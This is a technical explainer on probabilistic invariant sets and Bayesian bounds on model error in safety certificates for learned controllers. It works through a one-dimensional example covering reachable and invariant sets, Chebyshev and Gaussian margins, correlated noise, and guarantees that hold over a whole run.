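# Probabilistic invariant sets and Bayesian inference in safety certificates for learned controllers

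## Why does a learned controller need a probabilistic safety certificate?

A controller is a rule that sets what a machine does next based on its current condition. Examples range from a thermostat to the software that steers a self-driving car. Engineers have traditionally designed controllers by hand, but a program can also learn them from data. A safety certificate for a learned controller is a proof, under listed assumptions, that the machine will stay within its limits with a stated probability. One way to build the certificate is to combine probabilistic set invariance, which bounds how far random noise can push the machine, with Bayesian inference, which bounds how wrong the learned model of the machine may be.

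### The system and its limits

Control theorists describe the machine by a list of numbers, the state x. For a car these might be position, heading and speed. At each tick k of a clock the controller chooses an input u(k), such as a steering angle, and the state changes:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

The function f describes the dynamics, the regular part of the machine's behaviour. The disturbance w(k) is a random push, for instance from wind or a rough road. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form in which the noise may enter inside f and the controller may have only noisy measurements of the state. The simpler form above is enough here. The constraints are that the state must stay in an allowed set X (the car stays on the road) and the input in an allowed set U (the steering angle stays within its mechanical range).

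A system with a single number as its state will serve as the running example:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

The noise at each step is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The limit is |x| ≤ 1. The exact value of the coefficient a is unknown, and the best estimate is 1.

With that estimate the designer can plan a nominal trajectory z, the path the system would take with no noise and no model error. It follows z(k+1) = z(k) + v(k), where v is the planned input. The real state will stray from the plan, so the controller corrects for the error e = x − z by applying u = v − 0.5·e. An input that depends on the measured state is called feedback, and −0.5 is the feedback gain. If a is 1, the error obeys e(k+1) = 0.5·e(k) + w(k), so each step removes half of the old error before new noise arrives. Without the correction the noise would accumulate, and after 100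 steps the error would have a standard deviation of 1, as large as the limit.

### Why learning by trial breaks the limits

Reinforcement learning is the best-known way to obtain a controller by trial and error. A program applies inputs, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and adjusts its control rule, called a policy, towards inputs that earned more. Because the program learns what an input does by applying it, an accident may be the first evidence that the input is dangerous.

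The pursuit of reward can drive a system towards its limits, because extreme motions sometimes work better than slow, safe ones (*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This is harmless in a simulator but can do damage on hardware. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note that the standard algorithms don't guarantee that constraints will be satisfied, either during training or after deployment. Schoellig and colleagues' overview of methods also lists no intrinsic guarantee for reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics.

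*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation in which a policy-search program learned to steer a car along a periodic path, on a road with one metre of room on either side of the centre line. In the first 30 learning episodes, the unprotected car repeatedly ran off the road. When a safety filter checked the same program's inputs, the car stayed on the road in every episode. The filter is an algorithm that passes a proposed input if it is provably safe and otherwise changes it as little as possible.

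Another remedy is to write the constraints into the training procedure. Mestres and colleagues did this and proved that, with high probability, constraint violation throughout training stays below the bias of their estimates plus a term that vanishes as the number of trial runs grows. Their policies then worked on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, although some of the theorems' assumptions did not hold in those implementations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) enforces the constraints simultaneously on a finite sample of possible models and obtains high-probability safety during learning under regularity conditions. As recently as October 2025, *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, a paper on walking robots, described a guarantee of near-zero violations during learning as yet to be achieved.

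The argument for a separate certificate is that it does not depend on the task. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, object that most policy-based methods tie safety to one policy and so, potentially, to one task. A filter can work with any learning program or with a human driver. Mestres and colleagues reasonably reply that filtering individual inputs does not by itself find the best policy that respects the limits. The certificate therefore addresses a somewhat different and narrower problem than policy-based methods do.

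### Invariant sets

A proof of safety has to cover infinitely many future steps. The usual tool is an invariant set, a set S of states from which the next state is always in S. If S lies inside the allowed set X and x(0) ∈ S, then by induction x(k) ∈ S ⊆ X for every k. Checking one step from every state in S is therefore enough to prove safety for all time.

The check must also cover disturbances. A robust invariant set is one that the state never leaves once inside, for any disturbance within a known bound. In the running example with a = 1 and the plan "stay at zero", the state follows x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k). Suppose |w| never exceeds b. If |x(k)| ≤ r, then |x(k+1)| is at most 0.5·r + b, which is no larger than r exactly when r ≥ 2b. If b is 0.3, the interval |x| ≤ 0.6 is a robust invariant set, and it lies well inside the limit.

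Gaussian noise, however, has no bound b. Its density is positive everywhere, so from any point in any bounded set, the next disturbance has some chance of pushing the state out. No bounded set is therefore invariant with certainty. In the example, a state at the limit x = 1 moves on average to 0.5, and it crosses the limit if the noise exceeds 0.5. That is five standard deviations, so the probability is about one in 3.5 million, and it would stay above zero even if the interval were a thousand times wider.

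Real disturbances are finite, since no gust of wind has unlimited strength, but a bound that an engineer can defend tends to be loose. Here, any b above 0.5 makes r larger than 1, so with this gain no robust invariant set fits inside the limit. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly criticises most existing work for assuming known bounds, which are uncommon in practice and lead to overly cautious behaviour. Potentially unbounded errors also arise when a robot estimates its own position with standard tools such as the Kalman filter.

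The other option is to cut off the tails of the Gaussian, a common approximation according to Hewing (2020), in *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems*. If the designer cuts them off at three standard deviations, the bound of 0.3 used above, the actual Gaussian noise will exceed that bound in about one step in 370. The simulated car runs at ten steps a second, so the proof's assumption would fail roughly every 37 seconds. The state would usually stay within 0.6 anyway, because a single oversized disturbance is rarely enough to push it out. But the worst-case argument would no longer guarantee this, and it can't be used to calculate how often the state leaves.

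The guarantee therefore has to be probabilistic. The requirement becomes a chance constraint, Pr(x(k) ∈ X) ≥ p at each time step k. The invariant set becomes a probabilistic invariant set, meaning that if the state starts inside it, the state is inside at each later step with probability at least p. The state may leave and come back. Staying inside for an entire run is a stronger property and needs a separate argument. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a worst-case safety guarantee over an infinite horizon for bounded disturbances and a probabilistic guarantee for unbounded ones.

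### Noise and model error

So far the example has assumed that a is 1. If it is not, the error picks up an extra term:

e(k+1) = 0.5·e(k) + (a − 1)·x(k) + w(k)

The middle term is the model error, the difference between the true next state, without noise, and the one the nominal model predicts. It behaves differently from the disturbance w. Noise is drawn afresh at each step, so a push to the right doesn't help predict the next push. The coefficient a is fixed but unknown, so the model error is the same whenever the system returns to the same state.

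Suppose the plan is to hold the system at z = 0.8, and the true a is 1.1 instead of 1. At first the model error is only 0.08 per step, less than one standard deviation of the noise, but it always pushes the state outwards. Even without noise, the state drifts up until it settles at the constraint limit of 1.0, where the growth of 0.1 per step and the feedback correction of −0.1 cancel. With noise, the state fluctuates around this limit and violates the constraint in about half of the later steps. If the designer had treated the model error as independent noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, they would have calculated an average state of 0.8 and missed the drift.

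In *Probabilistic reachable and invariant sets for linear systems with correlated disturbance*, Fiacchini and Alamo (2021) argue that when a linear model approximates a nonlinear system, it is unrealistic to assume that the residual is uncorrelated with its own past. They therefore keep a single disturbance and bound its correlation over time.

Wabersich and colleagues instead split the error into noise and model error. They assume the distribution of the noise is known, so they can handle it with a probabilistic set. The model error depends on the state and the input, and its distribution is unknown, so they use Bayesian inference to bound it and a robust invariant set to account for every error within that bound. They need both methods because worst-case reasoning requires a bound, which Gaussian noise lacks, and the model error does not average out. More measurements reduce the uncertainty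 about a, but they don't make the next gust more predictable.

### Prior, posterior and credible set

Bayesian inference represents what is known about the parameter *a* as a probability distribution over its possible values. The distribution before any data is the prior. If the designer has only a rough idea of the machine, the prior might centre on 1 and spread widely. After each observed step, the method multiplies the weight of every candidate value by the probability of that step under that value, then rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives the posterior.

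In the running example, a single step gives information about a, because x(k+1) − u(k) = a·x(k) + w(k). If x(k) is 0.5 and x(k+1) − u(k) is 0.56, the estimate of a is 1.12 ± 0.2, where 0.2 is the noise of 0.1 divided by the state of 0.5. At x(k) = 0.1, the same noise gives an uncertainty of ±1, so the measurement is of little use. The informative measurements come from states far from zero, which are also the states closest to the limit. A learning controller therefore has a reason to approach the limit, regardless of any reward there.

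A credible set is a set of models that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. If values of a from 0.9 to 1.1 hold 95% of it, then with 95% posterior probability the model error (a − 1)·x is at most 0.1 in size everywhere within |x| ≤ 1. This range of possible errors is the model error set. It provides the hard bound that robust invariance requires, and the 95% probability applies to that bound as a whole.

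That 95% is a different kind of number from the probability of a gust. There is only one true a, and it either lies in the interval or does not. The percentage describes how uncertain we are about its value, given the prior and the data. It can mislead if the assumed form of the model is wrong, and Schoellig and colleagues warn of overconfidence in that case.

### Where the idea comes from

Work on probabilistic invariant sets began with Ernesto Kofman, José De Doná and María Seron. Their conference paper, *Probabilistic ultimate bounds and invariant sets for LTI systems with Gaussian disturbances* (2011), treated Gaussian noise. *Probabilistic set invariance and ultimate boundedness* (2012) covered a wider class of distributions and replaced guaranteed containment with "containment in probability". Their continuous-time sequel, *Computation of Continuous-Time Probabilistic Invariant Sets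 and Ultimate Bounds* (2014), showed that this definition relies on discrete time. In continuous time, white noise dominates over very short intervals, so enlarging the set does not protect a state that starts on its edge. They therefore had to restrict the starting points to a smaller inner set.

Few methods existed for computing such sets until *On a Correspondence between Probabilistic and Robust Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (Hewing, Carron and colleagues, 2018) linked them to the older theory of robust invariant sets. Under conditions that hold for common choices of region, a set designed to withstand every disturbance in, say, a 99% confidence region is also a probabilistic invariant set at the 99% level under the full, unbounded noise. This result justified the common practice of cutting off the noise distribution's tails, which had lacked a justification, and let researchers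 use the many existing robust methods to compute probabilistic invariant sets.

The filter has a separate origin. Wabersich and Zeilinger trace its architecture to 1998 work by Seto and colleagues, whose system switched between a trusted safety controller and experimental ones. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), by Wabersich and Zeilinger, presented a first version for learned inputs, covering linear systems with additive disturbances. In their 2019 preprint, Wabersich and colleagues combined Bayesian linear regression for the model, a robust set for its error, a probabilistic set for the noise, and a filter that uses the resulting margin while a controller learns. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in January 2022.

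## How is a probabilistic invariant set computed when the noise is known?

Suppose for now that the model is exact. Noise is then the only thing that separates the true state from the plan, and for a linear system with linear feedback the error e = x − z follows

e(k+1) = A·e(k) + w(k)

The matrix A combines the system's own dynamics with the feedback, and in the running example it is 0.5. A must be stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, so that old errors die out. The noise w has mean zero and is drawn independently at each step. The designer knows its covariance matrix W, which holds the variance of each component of w and the covariance of each pair. In the example, W is the variance, 0.1² = 0.01.

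### Starting at zero or anywhere inside

How large a set must be depends on where the error starts. A probabilistic reachable set R with level p is a set for which e(0) = 0 implies

Pr(e(k) ∈ R) ≥ p for every k ≥ 0

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets* (Hewing and Zeilinger, 2018) defines a probabilistic reachable set for an error that starts at zero, which suits a plan that begins at the measured state. A set S is a probabilistic invariant set with level p if, for every initial error e(0) ∈ S, Pr(e(k) ∈ S) ≥ p for every k ≥ 1. Both definitions apply to each step separately, as Gao's *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* notes for invariant sets.

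An invariant set has to be larger than a reachable set because its guarantee must hold from the worst starting point in the set, which in the running example is on the edge. There, the interval |e| ≤ 0.27 is a reachable set at the 98% level, as calculated below. But an error that starts at 0.27 moves on average to 0.135, and a push of 1.35 standard deviations is enough to carry it back out. This happens about 9% of the time, more than the 2% allowed. The smallest symmetric interval that meets the 98% level from every start inside it has a half-width of about 0.41. An error that starts on its edge has a 2% chance of being outside after the first step, and a lower chance at later steps because the starting error has shrunk further.

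### The covariance of the error

The usual construction of a reachable set begins with the covariance Σ(k) of the error at step k. Each new disturbance is independent of the existing error, so the covariances add:

Σ(k+1) = A·Σ(k)·A′ + W, with Σ(0) = 0

Here A′ is the transpose of A. Written out, Σ(k) is the sum W + A·W·A′ + A²·W·(A²)′ + … with k terms. Every term is positive semidefinite, so the covariance never shrinks from one step to the next, and because A is stable the sum converges. The recursion leaves the limit Σ unchanged, so Σ solves the Lyapunov equation

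A·Σ·A′ − Σ = −W

In the running example, this equation becomes 0.25·Σ − Σ = −0.01, so Σ is 0.0133 and the long-run standard deviation of the error is 0.115. Most of Σ comes from the latest push. No feedback gain can bring Σ below W, because the correction comes only after the push. A gain of −1 would make A zero and reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, but it would require larger corrections.

The reachable set is the ellipsoid

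R = {e : e′·Σ⁻¹·e ≤ r}

e′·Σ⁻¹·e is the squared distance of e from zero, measured in standard deviations. In one dimension it is e²/Σ, and R is the interval with half-width √(r·Σ). The remaining step is to choose r for the required probability.

Copying the formulas from Wabersich and colleagues' preprint into code would carry over two errors. The preprint omits the inverse from the ellipsoid and puts the transpose on the wrong side in the Lyapunov equation. Hewing and Zeilinger give both formulas correctly. Without the inverse, the interval in the running example would have a half-width of 20 instead of 0.27.

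### From covariance to probability

If the covariance is all the designer knows about the noise, r comes from Markov's inequality: a non-negative random quantity with mean m exceeds r with probability at most m/r. Fiacchini and Alamo apply this to the squared distance. Its mean is

E[e(k)′·Σ⁻¹·e(k)] = trace(Σ⁻¹·Σ(k)) ≤ trace(I) = n

where n is the number of state components and I is the identity matrix. The inequality holds because Σ(k) never exceeds Σ. The error therefore lies outside R with probability at most n/r, so R has level 1 − n/r. Control theorists usually call this the Chebyshev bound. For 98% in one dimension r has to be 50, and the half-width is √(50 × 0.0133) = 0.82.

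If the noise is Gaussian, the error is too, since it is a weighted sum of past disturbances. The squared distance e(k)′·Σ(k)⁻¹·e(k) then follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, and r is the p-quantile of that distribution, the value that the squared distance stays below with probability p. For p = 98% and n = 1, r is 5.41 and the half-width is 0.27.

The two answers differ by a factor of three because the Chebyshev bound also has to cover odd distributions, such as noise that has the same variance as the Gaussian but is zero about 98% of the time and otherwise jumps by about seven standard deviations. With the limit at |x| ≤ 1, the Chebyshev margin of 0.82 would confine the plan to within 0.18 of zero, which is hardly usable. The gap widens with the number of dimensions. For a car model with six state components, 98% requires r = 15 for Gaussian noise and r = 300 for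 the Chebyshev bound, a factor of 4.5 in width. The gap widens even faster with the required probability. At 99.99%, the half-widths in the running example are 0.45 for Gaussian noise and 11.5 for the Chebyshev bound.

The accuracy of the Gaussian figure, however, depends on how well the designer knows the noise. If the true standard deviation is 0.12 rather than 0.1, the error leaves |e| ≤ 0.27 about 5% of the time. Overestimating W only adds caution, so a designer who is unsure can use an upper bound.

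Moussa, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise*, work between the two extremes. They assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails fall off at least as fast as those of a Gaussian. The designer has to supply a matrix called the variance proxy, here written V, such that

E[exp(λ′·w)] ≤ exp(λ′·V·λ/2) for every vector λ

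A Gaussian satisfies this with V equal to its covariance, and any bounded noise with mean zero satisfies it for some V. For a fixed A, the proxy of the error obeys the same recursion as the covariance. If v is the proxy of the error in one direction, the error exceeds √(2·v·ln(1/δ)) in that direction with probability at most δ. With V = 0.01 in the running example and a risk of 1% on each side, the half-width is 0.35. At 99.99% it is 0.51. This bound removes most of the extra width from Chebyshev's inequality, and the designer doesn't have to claim that the noise is exactly Gaussian.

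Moussa and colleagues developed their method for a harder case in which A changes at random from step to step, unlike the fixed coefficient a in the running example. They compare a sub-Gaussian bound, which takes the worst value of A at every step, with a sub-exponential bound, which averages over A but allows somewhat heavier tails. In a simulated system with three state components, the sub-exponential bound was tighter when the allowed violation probability was above about 0.45%, and the sub-Gaussian bound was tighter below that. With one method of updating the proxy, the sub-Gaussian margin grew substantially over 60 steps, while a cruder method kept it much smaller.

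### Boxes and half-spaces

Limits usually apply to individual quantities, such as a steering angle or a distance from the centre line, and an ellipsoid is an awkward shape for that. Kofman and colleagues bound each coordinate separately. They divide the allowed risk 1 − p into shares p₁, …, pₙ and choose each bound bᵢ so that coordinate i exceeds it with probability at most pᵢ. The chance that at least one coordinate exceeds its bound is at most the sum of the shares, however the coordinates depend on each other. With Σᵢᵢ for the long-run variance of coordinate i, the bounds are

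bᵢ = √(Σᵢᵢ/pᵢ) for any distribution

bᵢ = √(2·Σᵢᵢ)·erf⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) for Gaussian noise

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, so that the second formula is the familiar two-sided Gaussian quantile. Kofman and colleagues derive these as probabilistic ultimate bounds: from any start, however far away, the state is eventually in the box with probability at least p at each step, if the designer lengthens every side by an arbitrarily small amount. An error that starts at zero needs neither the wait nor the extra length, so the same box is a reachable set.

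Under Gaussian noise, the box is narrower than the ellipsoid along each coordinate. At 98% in two dimensions, the ellipsoid extends 2.80 standard deviations along each axis, and a box that divides the risk equally between coordinates extends 2.58. In six dimensions, the figures are 3.88 and 2.94. With the Chebyshev bound, the equal-share box is no longer narrower, because the ellipsoid fits inside it and touches every side. The designer can still divide the risk unequally. For Gaussian noise in two dimensions, giving 1.9 of the 2 percentage points to the coordinate with the tightest limit lowers its bound to 2.35 standard deviations and raises the other to 3.29.

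For a single one-sided limit, Hewing and Zeilinger suggest a half-space whose boundary is parallel to the limit. At 98% probability, this requires a margin of only 2.05 standard deviations in the direction of the limit, regardless of how many dimensions the state has.

For sets other than the ellipsoids, one has to check that a set that contains the error with the required probability in the long run also does so at earlier steps. Hewing and Zeilinger prove this for symmetric convex sets when the noise belongs to a class of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian. It can fail otherwise. For example, if A is 0.5 and each push is +1 or −1 with equal probability, an error that starts at zero is ±1 after one step and ±0.5 or ±1.5 after two. The interval |e| ≤ 0.6 therefore contains the error half the time at step 2 but never at step 1.

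Kofman and colleagues' invariant sets are also boxes, but in coordinates that make A diagonal, so each coordinate evolves on its own. A coordinate that starts at its bound b moves on average to |λ|·b, where λ is its eigenvalue. The gap b·(1 − |λ|) must be wide enough that the next disturbance rarely crosses it. In discrete time the first step is critical, and b is the noise quantile divided by 1 − |λ|. In the running example, the 98% Gaussian quantile of 0.233 gives a half-width of 0.47. The Chebyshev bound gives 1.41, which does not fit inside the limit.

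### From robust to probabilistic invariance

The figure of 0.47 also follows from a more general result, which is not restricted to boxes. Consider the ellipsoid of disturbances

D = {w : w′·W⁻¹·w ≤ r}

and pretend that the noise never leaves it. If a set S is robustly invariant under this pretence, so that A·s + w lies in S for every s in S and every w in D, then S is a probabilistic invariant set for the actual noise. Its level is 1 − n/r for any distribution with covariance W, and the chi-squared level for Gaussian noise. This is the ellipsoidal case of the link that *On a Correspondence between Probabilistic and Robust Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* established.

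With r chosen for 98%, each disturbance has a 2% chance of falling outside D, so the chance that 100 in a row fall inside is only 13%. But by the theorem, the state is in S at step 100 with probability 98%, so the proof can't rely on the noise having stayed in D.

Fiacchini and Alamo prove it by splitting the state x(k) into x̄(k) + e(k), a part without noise and a part that consists only of noise:

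x̄(k+1) = A·x̄(k), with x̄(0) = x(0)

e(k+1) = A·e(k) + w(k), with e(0) = 0

They then compare two sets for e(k). The ellipsoid E(k) = {e : e′·Σ(k)⁻¹·e ≤ r} comes from the covariance and, by the Markov argument, contains e(k) with probability at least 1 − n/r. The set B(k) contains every value e(k) could reach if every disturbance stayed in D. It is defined by B(0) = {0} and B(k+1) = A·B(k) ⊕ D, where ⊕ means adding every point of one set to every point of the other.

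The main step of the proof is to show that E(k) lies inside B(k). In one dimension, independent errors combine to a total of √(A²·Σ(k) + W), while worst-case errors add up to |A|·√Σ(k) + √W. The first total is never larger than the second, because the hypotenuse of a right triangle is never longer than the other two sides together. In higher dimensions, Fiacchini and Alamo take any point e of E(k+1), whose matrix is M = A·Σ(k)·A′ + W, and write it as the sum of A·Σ(k)·A′·M⁻¹·e, which lies in A·E(k), and W·M⁻¹·e, which lies in D. Since E(1) and B(1) both equal D, the inclusion holds at every later step by induction.

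In the running example at 98% with Gaussian noise, the two sets separate quickly:

| Step | Standard deviation of the error | Half-width of E(k) | Half-width of B(k) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.112 | 0.260 | 0.349 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.267 | 0.407 |
| Limit | 0.115 | 0.269 | 0.465 |

The last part of the proof shows that x̄(k) ⊕ B(k) lies in S at every step. At step 0 this set is just the starting point x(0), which is in S by assumption. If the set lies in S at step k, then at the next step it is

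A·(x̄(k) ⊕ B(k)) ⊕ D ⊆ A·S ⊕ D ⊆ S

where the final inclusion is the robust invariance of S. So whenever e(k) is in B(k), the state is in S. That happens with probability at least 1 − n/r, because B(k) contains E(k).

By this theorem, the earlier rule for robust invariant intervals, a half-width of at least 2b, also gives probabilistic invariant sets. With b = 0.233, the minimum half-width is 0.47. The interval |x| ≤ 0.6, which came from cutting off the Gaussian at three standard deviations, is a probabilistic invariant set at the 99.7% level.

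The condition is sufficient but not necessary, which is why 0.47 exceeds the minimum of 0.41. In one dimension, the excess arises because D accounts for large pushes in both directions, although a state at the edge of the interval is likely to leave it in only one.

In higher dimensions a computer has to search for S. For an ellipsoidal S, Fiacchini and Alamo turn the invariance condition into a matrix inequality with one extra scalar, τ. For a fixed τ the problem is convex, and they prove that it has a solution for every τ from the largest absolute eigenvalue of A up to but not including 1. Finding the smallest ellipsoid may require searching over all τ from 0 to 1.

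Wang, Hoang and Gros (2024), in *Robustifying Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems with Chance Constraints*, compute polytopes (bounded sets with flat faces). The designer chooses the directions of the faces, and a linear program finds the smallest robustly invariant polytope with those directions. The paper also drops the requirement that the noise has mean zero and centres D on the mean instead. If the Gaussian noise in the running example had a mean of 0.05, the invariant interval would run from −0.37 to 0.57. But the paper's method assumes only a known mean and covariance, so it uses the Chebyshev radius, which again gives the unusable 1.41 in the running example.

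### Noise that is correlated in time

The covariance recursion requires the draws to be independent, but real disturbances often are not. A gust of wind can last longer than the tenth of a second between two steps of the simulated car. The error of a linear model used in place of a nonlinear system is also correlated. The usual remedy is to describe the disturbance as independent noise passed through a linear filter, and to include the filter in the model. Fiacchini and Alamo object that this removes the correlation only if the disturbance really arises that way.

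If the designer ignores correlation in the noise, the error can be outside the set much more often than expected. Suppose the Gaussian noise in the running example still has a standard deviation of 0.1, but each draw has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous one, 0.64 with the one before that, and so on. Noise that has pushed the error to the right is now likely to push it right again. The long-run standard deviation of the error rises from 0.115 to 0.176, and the error is outside |e| ≤ 0.27 about 13% of the time, instead of the 2% the designer expected.

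Fiacchini and Alamo's solution is to replace W with a larger matrix Γ, which they call a correlation bound. It has to satisfy

A·E[e(k)·w(k)′] + E[w(k)·e(k)′]·A′ + E[w(k)·w(k)′] ⪯ Γ for every k

where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. The first two terms measure how strongly the existing error lines up with the next push. For independent noise they are zero, and Γ can equal W. In general Σ(k+1) ⪯ A·Σ(k)·A′ + Γ, where Σ(k) now stands for E[e(k)·e(k)′]. The ellipsoids and the correspondence theorem then carry over with Γ in place of W. The chi-squared level requires in addition that the whole noise sequence is jointly Gaussian with mean zero.

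To compute Γ, the designer needs an upper bound C on E[w(k)·w(k)′] and three constants that describe how fast the correlation fades. In one dimension, the squared correlation between draws j steps apart, relative to C, must be at most α + β·γʲ with γ below 1. The constant α covers anything that never fades, such as a non-zero mean, and the other term covers the rest. Their formula then becomes

Γ = C·[α·A²/(q − A²) + β·γ·A²/(q − γ·A²) + 1/(1 − q)]

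where q can be any number between A² and 1, and the designer picks the one that makes Γ smallest. For the correlated noise above, C is 0.01, α is 0, β is 1 and γ is 0.8² = 0.64. The best q is 0.4, which gives Γ = 0.0233. At 98%, the reachable half-width grows from 0.27 to 0.41 and the invariant half-width from 0.47 to 0.71. In this example the formula loses nothing, since 0.0233 is also the smallest Γ that satisfies the definition.

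In the extreme case, the disturbance is drawn at random once and then stays constant. With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula gives Γ = 0.03 and the reachable half-width becomes 0.47, which equals the limit of B(k) in the table. A constant disturbance accumulates without cancelling, just as worst-case disturbances do, so treating it probabilistically does not reduce the half-width.

The numerical test in Fiacchini and Alamo's paper is fairly undemanding. They generated noise from a system that switched between two modes by an unknown rule, started 1,000 runs on the edge of the invariant ellipsoid, and followed each for 100 steps. The share of runs outside the ellipsoid always stayed below the allowed level. But the allowed levels were 10% to 50%, far looser than a safety engineer would accept, and the noise was so weakly correlated that Γ was only about 16% larger than C.

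Fiacchini and Alamo suggest estimating the bounds from data, but the theorem assumes that the bounds are true, so it doesn't cover estimation error. They also chose starting points that were independent of the noise. That independence fails in the middle of a run, because a state near the edge probably got there through a series of outward pushes, and correlated noise makes further outward pushes likely. The guarantee therefore holds from the original start and can't simply be restarted at a later measurement.

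### Sets from samples

A designer with a good simulator can skip most of this algebra by simulating the error in N independent runs, recording |e| at a late step of each, and taking the largest value as the half-width. The resulting interval covers less than 98% of the long-run distribution only if all N errors fall within the central 98%, which has probability 0.98ᴺ, or just under 0.1% for N = 342. Such methods, often called scenario methods, also work for correlated noise and unusual distributions.

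The guarantee is now a 98% level that holds with 99.9% confidence. The 99.9% refers to the random sample drawn at the design stage. An unlucky sample produces a set that is too small, and it stays too small for as long as the machine uses it. Schaich and Cannon raise this objection to sampling methods. They instead parameterise the set of disturbances and optimise its shape, subject to a constraint on its probability, to make the resulting robustly invariant set as large as possible. Moussa and colleagues compared their bounds with results from 100,000 simulated runs, and they also point out that such results certify nothing by themselves.

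### When the clock runs faster

Everything so far applies at discrete time steps, and the invariant set depends on the interval between them. In continuous time, as the previous section mentioned, starting on the edge of S is always unsafe, so Kofman and colleagues allow starts only in a copy of S shrunk by a factor c below 1. By their formula, in one dimension S must be 1/√(1 − c²) times as wide as the long-run reachable set. This makes S 15% wider than the reachable set if the starts fill the inner half of S and 2.3 times as wide if they fill the inner 90%. The required width goes to infinity as c approaches 1.

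The same thing happens gradually in discrete time. If a controller that is already fast runs 100 times faster, each step has a tenth of the noise, but the feedback removes only a hundredth as much of the error. The invariant set becomes about 10 times wider, while the reachable set hardly changes. A designer who can start the error at zero therefore has good reason to use the reachable set.

In continuous time, feedback has the advantage of not having to wait for the next time step. Kofman and colleagues prove that, for single-input systems whose noise enters through the same channel as the input, any desired box can be achieved at any probability below 1 with a suitable feedback gain. They develop this into a design method in *Continuous-time probabilistic ultimate bounds and invariant sets* (Kofman, De Doná and colleagues, 2016). In discrete time, the noise from a single step limits how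 small the sets can be. For the running example at 98%, no gain can bring the half-width of either set below 0.233.

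## Does being safe at each moment mean being safe throughout a run?

Being safe at each moment does not mean being safe throughout a run. If the state is inside a set with probability 98% at each step, a run of 1,000 steps can still contain 20 violations on average, because each step adds 0.02 expected violations however the steps depend on each other. The dependence determines how the violations are spread across runs, and both of the following cases satisfy the 98% bound. If the disturbance is drawn at random at the start of each run and then stays constant, 2% of runs might violate the limit at every step and the other 98% never. If every run instead contains exactly 20 violations at random times, no run is safe throughout.

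In the running example, the feedback halves the old error at each step, so the dependence between errors at different steps fades quickly. The error leaves the interval |e| ≤ 0.27 about 17 separate times per 1,000 steps, and the chance that it stays inside for all 1,000 steps is less than one in a million.

For some limits, occasional violations matter little, as when a room is too cold for 20 minutes out of 1,000. But a car that leaves the road even once may crash, so its controller needs whole-run invariance, which means that the probability of the state staying inside the set at every step of the run must meet the required level.

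### Dividing the risk among the steps

The simplest way to get a whole-run guarantee is to divide the allowed risk among the steps, as Kofman and colleagues' boxes divide it among coordinates. Both rely on the union bound: the total risk is at most the sum of the shares. For 99% over 1,000 steps, the designer allows each step a risk of one in 100,000 and computes the reachable set at that level as before. For an error that starts at zero, the half-widths are:

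| Assumption about the noise | 98% at each step | 99% over 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Sub-Gaussian | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Known variance only (Chebyshev) | 0.82 | 36.5 |

With Gaussian noise, the plan has to stay within 0.49 of zero instead of 0.73, a significant but tolerable restriction. The Chebyshev margin is useless because it is more than 36 times the limit. Longer runs add little to the Gaussian margin because the Gaussian tail falls so fast. For a million steps at 99%, the required half-width is 0.66.

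The union bound ignores dependence between steps, so it is loose when violations cluster. Here it is nearly tight, because an error that has just passed 0.51 is very likely to be back inside at the next step. A wrong noise model is a larger concern. If the true standard deviation is 0.12 rather than 0.1, the chance of leaving |e| ≤ 0.51 during the run rises from 1% to about 20%. With the 98% per-step guarantee, the same mistake raised the per-step risk from 2% to only 5%.

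The starting point matters less than it did for step-by-step sets, because a start on the edge is dangerous only for the first few steps, and the margin for the other steps is already wide. A half-width of 0.53 is enough to guarantee that a run from any start inside the interval has a 99% probability of staying inside for all 1,000 steps.

### Sets in which a controller can keep the state

The union bound works with a fixed feedback rule and a linear error. Gao, Johansson and Xie treat a more general problem, in which the system can be nonlinear, the noise can depend on the state, and the controller can choose any input in U. They call a set S an N-step probabilistic controlled invariant set with level p if, for every start x(0) in S, there is a policy with

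Pr(x(k) ∈ S for every k = 0, 1, …, N) ≥ p

An infinite-horizon set must satisfy the same condition for all k ≥ 0, under a policy that does not change over time. The requirement "for every k" is now inside the probability, so a single violation makes the whole run a failure.

To compute such a set, they use dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem over many steps by starting from the last one. Suppose first that there are finitely many states and inputs, and let T(y | x, u) be the probability of moving from x to y under input u. Let V(k, x) be the highest achievable probability of staying in S from step k to the end, given that the state at step k is x. At the end there is nothing left to survive, so V(N, x) = 1 for every x in S. For earlier steps,

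V(k, x) = max over u of Σ T(y | x, u)·V(k+1, y), summed over y in S

The sum includes only states in S, so any path that leaves S contributes nothing, even if it later returns. After N backward steps, V(0, x) is the highest probability of staying in S for the whole run starting from x, and the maximising inputs form the best policy. With a continuous state, the sum becomes an integral.

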